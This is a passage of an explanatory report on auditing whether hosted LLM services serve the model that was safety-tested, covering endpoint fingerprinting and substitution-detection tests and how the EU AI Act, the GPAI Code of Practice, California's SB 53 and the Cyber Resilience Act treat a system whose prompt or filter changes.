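| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

Models from other developers were easy to detect, but the previous release of the same model was the hardest. Doubling the number of requests raised the 33 per cent figure to 62 per cent and the 69 per cent figure to 93 per cent, but left the 0 per cent figure unchanged. Even when a quarter of the answers came from the old release on the developer's platform, API-TAIL detected at most 7 per cent of cases with long answers. The same release was much easier to detect when an outside host served it, so the platform's default settings probably made the old release's answers look typical of the newer model.

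This is a serious gap for someone relying on a safety test, because two releases of one model can refuse different requests. The simulated services also took their genuine answers from the auditors' own copy in its default configuration, so the figures may differ for a real host with other settings.

The list of permitted configurations affects both error rates. When Mei and colleagues left penalties for repeated words off the list, the false-alarm rate for Alibaba's own Qwen service rose to 27 per cent with short answers. A longer list makes false alarms less common but can raise the threshold and let more substitutes through. The researchers also calibrated adapted versions of model equality testing and the rank-based test on the same list. With short answers, these caught none of the main substitutes at the 10 per cent rate.

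API-TAIL is practical for an auditor who has the model's weights. An audit costs less than 16 cents in requests and takes two to eight minutes on one GPU. The hospital couldn't use it on a closed model, because it wouldn't have the weights.

### Kimi K2 on different hosts

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a tool for detecting when a service changes. It sends the service 800 very short requests every few hours and compares the answers with an earlier set.

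The program turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar answers close together. It then calculates the energy distance, which is twice the average distance between answers from different sets, minus the average distance within the first set and the average distance within the second. If those averages are 5, 3 and 4, the energy distance is 2 × 5 − 3 − 4 = 3. Two sets from the same distribution would have an energy distance of about 0. A permutation test checks whether the distance is larger than chance would explain.

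A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would wrongly report a change about once in every 20 checks, or every few days at this pace. Stability Monitor therefore combines the evidence from successive checks, using a statistical method designed for repeated testing, and reports a change only when the total passes a threshold.

In controlled trials, Leshin and colleagues changed the model family, the version, the serving software, the precision of the weights, or the temperature. The monitor detected almost every change at the next hourly check. The exception was a temperature reduction from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 checks to detect.

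They also monitored several hosts of Moonshot's Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. In November 2025, they found no changes in Moonshot's own service but found one in nearly every check of DeepInfra's version. Each host's answers were also distinctive enough to identify it.

The results don't show that DeepInfra replaced the model, because rounding differences between machines and the number of requests a machine handles at once can also change the answers. In December the monitor reported a change at another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

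Project VAIL's *Introducing Stability Arena and The Seven Metrics of Model Hosting* distinguishes a service's stability from its fidelity to the developer's version of the model, because a host's answers can stay consistent for months while differing from the developer's.

### When a system prompt looks like another model

Wang and colleagues tested how easily a host's system prompt could lead to a false accusation that the host had changed the model. They took five openly published models, kept the weights and settings fixed, and varied the system prompt. The three prompts were a single space, "You are a helpful assistant," and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. Because the weights never changed, a test that reported a different model in any of the 15 cases would be wrong.

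| Test | False accusations in 15 cases |
|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 10 (67%) |
| Rank-based test | 8 (53%) |
| LLMmap (adapted) | 3 (20%) |
| AgentProv | 1 (7%) |

The single space alone made model equality testing reject three of the five models. Hosts often make such changes. Wang and colleagues scanned 75 services on OpenRouter and found that 44 per cent departed from the model's official chat template.

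They found this by counting tokens. A host usually reports how many tokens it processed, and the customer can count how many it sent. On one Llama service, the host's count was 25 tokens higher than the number sent, which suggests that the host had added a hidden prompt. The hospital could run the same check on any model with a public tokenizer.

AgentProv, a test Wang and colleagues propose, compares models by which tools they choose rather than by the wording of their answers. It offers a model several tools that would do the same job, such as three email services, and records its choice. Running 20 such situations 50 times each takes 1,000 requests. The test told the two models apart in all 630 pairs among 36 models.

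AgentProv found seven of nine services on OpenRouter consistent with the named model. Model equality testing accepted one of the nine, and the rank-based test accepted two. Nobody outside the hosts knows which verdicts were right. AgentProv has little power to detect partial substitution. In the trial, it missed both substitutes when half the requests went to the real model.

A test that ignores the system prompt won't lead the hospital to wrongly accuse a provider of replacing the model when it has only added a prompt. But the test also won't detect a hidden prompt that could change how the model answers questions about drug combinations. If the evaluator tested the model without that prompt, the hospital has good reason to want to be alerted.

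### What counts as the same model

Researchers disagree about which changes an audit should tolerate. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's identity as its family and number of parameters, so a 4-bit copy is still the same model. API-TAIL's list of legitimate configurations also includes 8-bit and 4-bit weights. IRIS, by contrast, treats differences in precision as real deviations, and its test could tell apart 14 of 15 pairs of hosts serving the same open model. It leaves temperature changes out of scope because they bring a provider no extra profit.

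Some of this disagreement arises because audits have different purposes. A customer disputing a bill mainly wants to know whether it got the model it paid for, and temperature has little to do with that. A customer relying on a safety test needs to know about any change to the tested configuration.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, offer a way to make the choice explicit. They study coding agents, whose providers often control the system prompt and how much the model reasons before it answers. In their method, a provider's claim consists of a model and a list of authorised configurations, which they call a deployment contract. The auditor collects reference results for every configuration on the list and rejects the claim only if none of them can explain the evidence.

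For Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, the list had nine entries, including reasoning on or off, several system prompts and the official 8-bit weights. The official 4-bit version was not on it, so CertClaim treats that version as a substitute.

Comparing the service with only the default configuration led to many false accusations. In Lu and colleagues' own measurements, this comparison flagged 68.6 per cent of honest Qwen audits, compared with 1.4 per cent when they used all nine configurations. Collecting more data made the problem worse, because an authorised change alters the answers and a larger sample makes that difference easier to detect. Across six settings with open models, quadrupling the length of the audit raised the average false-alarm rate for measurements of the agent's behaviour from 23.7 to 37.0 per cent.

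A more tolerant threshold wouldn't help much. In the Qwen experiments, three of the authorised configurations had a larger effect on the agent's behaviour than three altered versions of the weights did. Any threshold loose enough to accept those configurations would also have accepted those altered versions.

CertClaim also requires a single configuration to match all the evidence. Suppose a substitute model's answers are as long as the real model's with reasoning on, but its tool choices match the real model's with reasoning off. Each measurement matches an authorised configuration, but no authorised configuration matches both, so the auditor rejects the claim.

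Lu and colleagues tried the method in 18 settings, covering eight named models, including Claude Opus 5.5, and it met their target for false alarms in every setting. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it detected 97 per cent of the substitutes on average. It was weakest at detecting a version of Mistral's Devstral whose weights had been blended with a small share of its predecessor's. In the same trials, AgentProv wrongly flagged 20 per cent of honest services even in their default configuration, a much worse result than its designers found. But Lu and colleagues had rebuilt AgentProv from its description and may not have reproduced it exactly.

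Whoever writes the list decides what a pass means. If Example Health authorised both reasoning modes but the evaluator had tested only one, the service could pass while running an untested configuration. To support a safety claim, the list should contain only configurations the evaluator tested.

### What a pass or a failure lets an operator say

If the service passes, the hospital can say that on a certain date, for a certain set of requests, it found no significant difference between the service and the reference. If the evaluator supplied the reference answers, it can also say that the service was consistent with the tested system. It should report the test's power too, for example that the test would have caught a 10 per cent substitution by a particular model about half the time. It can't say that the weights are identical, that the model would behave the same way on other questions,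 or that the provider won't change it next week. A provider who knows the test may be able to defeat it.

A failed test shows that the answers differ from the reference by more than chance and the permitted configurations would usually explain, but it doesn't show why. Wang and colleagues say that a failure is not proof of substitution or misconduct, and Miao and colleagues note that extra tools, a document search or other changes in the serving software could also cause one.

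False alarms matter more when few providers cheat. Suppose 1 host in 20 diverts 10 per cent of its requests, and the hospital uses the 200-request test from the earlier calculation. The share of failing hosts that are dishonest is

(0.05 × 0.52) / (0.05 × 0.52 + 0.95 × 0.016) ≈ 0.63

so more than a third of the hosts that failed would be honest. Among those that passed, the dishonest share would fall only from 5 per cent to about 2.5. The calculation also assumes that every honest host uses a permitted configuration. If some add an unlisted system prompt, an even larger share of the failures would be false accusations of substitution.

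A single failed test is therefore not enough evidence to accuse a provider of fraud. The hospital should repeat the test with new requests, compare token counts and ask the provider what has changed. If the difference persists, the hospital no longer has good grounds for applying the old safety result to the service. To protect its patients, it should then repeat the safety test, even if the cause is still unknown.

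## The EU AI Act and California's SB 53: when a changed system must be assessed or reported again

An operator that finds a difference between the tested system and the deployed one may want to know whether the provider was legally required to test again or report the change. The EU AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers AI systems sold or used in the EU, and California's SB 53 covers developers of the largest models. Under both laws, some changes trigger new duties, and the company that made the change usually decides first whether it is big enough to trigger them.

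Suppose a California company with annual revenue above $500 million trained model X and sells European hospitals an assistant that uses X to warn nurses about dangerous drug combinations. After launch, the company keeps the weights but replaces the system prompt and the safety filter.

### Which duties apply, and from when

The AI Act's strictest rules are for high-risk systems. These include systems with a purpose listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, and AI in products that already need third-party assessment under EU safety law, such as many medical devices. The drug assistant would probably be in the second group.

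These rules don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI Act: documentation of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then) |
| SB 53: transparency reports | 1 January 2026 |
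| AI Act: high-risk systems listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: bill of materials | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

A high-risk system already on the market when the Act's requirements start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A recital in the original Act treats a significant change as in substance the same as a "substantial modification". If the company launches the drug assistant in 2027 and replaces the prompt and filter in 2029, the assistant could therefore lose its exemption, which gives the company a reason to describe the change as minor.

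### Versions and changes in high-risk systems

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines as the process of demonstrating whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider also writes technical documentation, which the European Commission's *Annex IV* says must include:

- the system's version and how it relates to earlier versions
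- the versions of relevant software or firmware
- any changes the provider has planned in advance, and how the system will stay compliant after them
- test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible
- relevant changes the provider makes over the system's lifetime.

The signature on a test report shows who takes responsibility for it, but Annex IV doesn't require the report to identify the tested files by digest. A provider could therefore keep a signed report on "version 2.3" without recording which prompt and filter that version contained.

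*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (CERRE, 2026) explains that a change is a substantial modification under the Act if it occurs after the system is on the market or in use, the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. According to *Recital 128*, a system changed in this way counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment. Changes in a system that keeps learning after launch are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and the assessment covered them. CERRE is a think tank whose series received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft.

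A provider can therefore reduce later reassessments by planning for more changes in the initial assessment. CERRE gives the example of a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment tool with a newer one, significantly affecting the tool's accuracy. Even then, whether the change counts as substantial depends partly on whether the initial assessment anticipated it.

A planned change can still make an old test result useless to an operator. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to monitor patients afterwards. The second system's alarm thresholds depend on the first system's score. The first vendor recalibrates its model under an approved plan, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients, but the second system now receives inputs outside the range its vendor tested. Neither system has clearly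 undergone a substantial modification, yet the alarms may work less well.

According to the Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product rules, providers doing a new conformity assessment don't have to repeat tests on aspects the modification doesn't affect. This guidance is harder to apply to a changed system prompt than to a changed machine part, because the provider may have to rerun most of the tests to find out what the new prompt has affected.

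A series of minor updates can also add up to a substantial change. CERRE suggests that regulators could require periodic checks for this, though it warns that the checks would add to providers' costs.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Their providers must write technical documentation, keep it up to date and, on request, give it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. This documentation covers the model's architecture, release date, training and test results. Providers must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, and this must include the versions of relevant software. Providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also evaluate them and reduce serious risks.

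Providers can voluntarily follow the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they meet these duties. They can rely on a code the Commission has found adequate, but according to the omnibus, such codes have limited legal effect and don't create a presumption of conformity.

Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter give the AI Office a Model Report on each model with systemic risk. The report describes the model's versions, includes the system prompt, and explains why the company considers the risks acceptable. The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The Code's examples include further training, access to new tools, a material change in how people use the model, and a serious incident.

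If a deliberate change triggers the update, the company must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before it releases the change. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each update has a version number, a date and a list of what changed.

The Code can therefore apply even if the weights stay the same. If model X's report relied on the old filter blocking requests for help with biological weapons, and the new filter blocks fewer of them, the company should update the report before it switches filters. A change in how well the filter blocks bad drug advice probably wouldn't require an update, because the report covers large-scale risks. In either case, the hospital may not see the full report, because the company sends it to the AI Office.

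### What SB 53 requires before a release

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.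 A system card can serve as the report.

SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that describes how the developer decides when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53 also doesn't define "material modification", a phrase the law uses for changes to the framework.

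It is unclear whether a new prompt and filter could count as a substantial modification of a *model*. The law defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which is broad enough to include them. But its rule for counting computing power gives fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as examples of material modifications, and both change the weights. A developer could reasonably defend either reading, and could settle the matter by naming prompts and filters in its framework.

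### The same weights with a new prompt and filter

The result for the drug assistant depends on what the new prompt and filter do. The table covers cases where the high-risk rules already apply and the original assessment didn't anticipate the change.

| Effect of the new prompt and filter | AI Act, high-risk rules | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer wording, same advice | Probably a routine update | Probably no new report |
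| More dangerous drug combinations go unflagged | Substantial if it affects compliance, for example with accuracy requirements | Probably no new report |
| The assistant starts recommending doses | Probably substantial, because its purpose has changed | Probably no new report |
| The system starts helping with biological weapons | Substantial if it affects compliance | Strong case for a new report |

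SB 53 treats drug advice differently because its risk assessments cover only catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people in one of the ways the law lists. CERRE has proposed that official guidance include replaced guardrails, and revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities, among the changes that could affect a high-risk system's compliance. As of June 2026, the Commission had not yet issued its own guidelines on substantial modification.

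Under both laws, the company is expected to know about the change because it made it. The AI Act will also require the company to monitor its system after sale, and the hospital to monitor the system's operation and report risks. If a third party makes the change, the information may not reach everyone who needs it. CERRE finds no direct duty on the third party to notify the original provider.

The company first judges whether a change requires a new assessment or report. For a medical device, it must also get its notified body (an organisation authorised to assess products) to approve planned changes that could affect safety. Most systems listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act don't need an outside assessor, so a recruitment company would decide alone unless a regulator stepped in later. Under SB 53, the developer decides using its own published test, and only California's attorney general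 can take it to court.

If the hospital itself makes a substantial edit to the prompt, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to get the system assessed. Under the omnibus, the original company must help by supplying technical documentation, explaining known failures and giving targeted access for testing. Authorities can fine a company that refuses. The duty to help doesn't apply if the company clearly said that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

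**What the hospital can demand.** Once the high-risk rules apply, the hospital will be entitled to instructions that list the changes the provider planned in advance. It has no general right to the technical documentation, which is for regulators and notified bodies. It could use its contract to ask for more:

- the digests of the weights, prompt and filter before and after the change
- a test report that identifies the new versions by those digests
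- the company's written reasons for deciding that the change was or wasn't substantial.

A company that builds a high-risk system from other companies' components is in a stronger position, because the Act requires it to have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models are exempt. The agreement could require a model supplier to provide digests and notice of changes, but the Act doesn't make those terms mandatory.

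### Who can check that the system is the assessed one

The AI Act and SB 53 both depend on telling an existing system from a changed one, but neither requires a provider to prove to its customers which version they are using.

| Text | Closest requirement | Technical method |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, technical documentation | Versions, changes and signed test reports | None named |
| AI Act, declaration of conformity | A name and a reference that identify the system unambiguously | None named |
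| Code of Practice, model documentation form | Evidence of the model's origin and authenticity, where available | A secure hash, as an example |
| SB 53 | A published account of how the developer protects unreleased weights from tampering | None named |

The reference in a provider's declaration of conformity could be a digest, but it could also be a product name and version number. The Code comes closest to calling for a digest, since its form suggests a hash for downloadable models and a web address for hosted ones. A web address wouldn't have helped anyone detect OpenAI's April 2025 change to GPT-4o. None of these texts calls for a cryptographic signature on the model or for remote attestation.

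Regulators are better able than customers to check whether a deployed system is the one that was assessed. A notified body can examine the trained model if other evidence isn't enough. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can order a company to give it access, explain how a system works and keep relevant data, and it can fine the company for misleading answers. An investigator could therefore compare the files in use with the company's records. This comparison would be much more reliable if the company had recorded digests of the files during the original assessment, but the law doesn't require that.

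### The Cyber Resilience Act's bill of materials

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/2847) sets security rules for products with digital elements, meaning most software and connected devices. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must keep a software bill of materials in a commonly used, machine-readable format. The bill must cover at least the product's top-level dependencies, which are the components it uses directly. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents.

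A company whose product uses the LiteLLM gateway directly would have to list LiteLLM, but not necessarily the libraries that LiteLLM uses. The Act doesn't require digests, or a separate entry for model weights as the voluntary G7 guidance does. Manufacturers don't have to publish the list or give it to customers, but regulators can ask for it.

The drug assistant would fall outside this law if it counts as a medical device, because medical devices have their own rules. A purely hosted AI service may also fall outside it, since the law covers remote processing only when a product needs it to perform one of its functions. For many AI systems, the hospital would still have to negotiate for a bill of materials.

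### Leaving the method open or prescribing it

California's legislators deliberately let companies choose the standards for their safety plans. According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 53, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these plans. Anthropic argues that transparency rules should be flexible and lightweight so that they can adapt as best practice develops. CERRE warns that rigid criteria could quickly fall behind the technology.

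The limits of the current tools give this argument some support. If lawmakers had made remote attestation compulsory in 2024, the physical attacks published in 2025 would have weakened the required evidence within a year. A rule requiring cryptographic proofs would be impractical for most services today because the proofs take so much computing. A rule requiring a new assessment whenever a digest changed would make providers retest a system even after a change as small as a spelling correction.

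The argument for prescribing a method is that providers who choose their own evidence can choose evidence nobody else can check. A version number satisfies Annex IV and takes almost no effort to provide, but two companies can mean quite different things by "the same version". If every provider recorded the same facts in the same way, customers could compare providers more easily, and small customers wouldn't have to negotiate for those facts.

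Lawmakers could reasonably prescribe digests while leaving the rest open. Digests take little computation, and the method is old and well tested. A rule could require providers to record a digest for each part of the configuration during an assessment, include the digests in the test report, and tell customers when any of them changes. The provider would still decide whether a change was substantial, but the hospital would know that something had changed. With a hosted service, the hospital would still have to trust the digests the provider reports.
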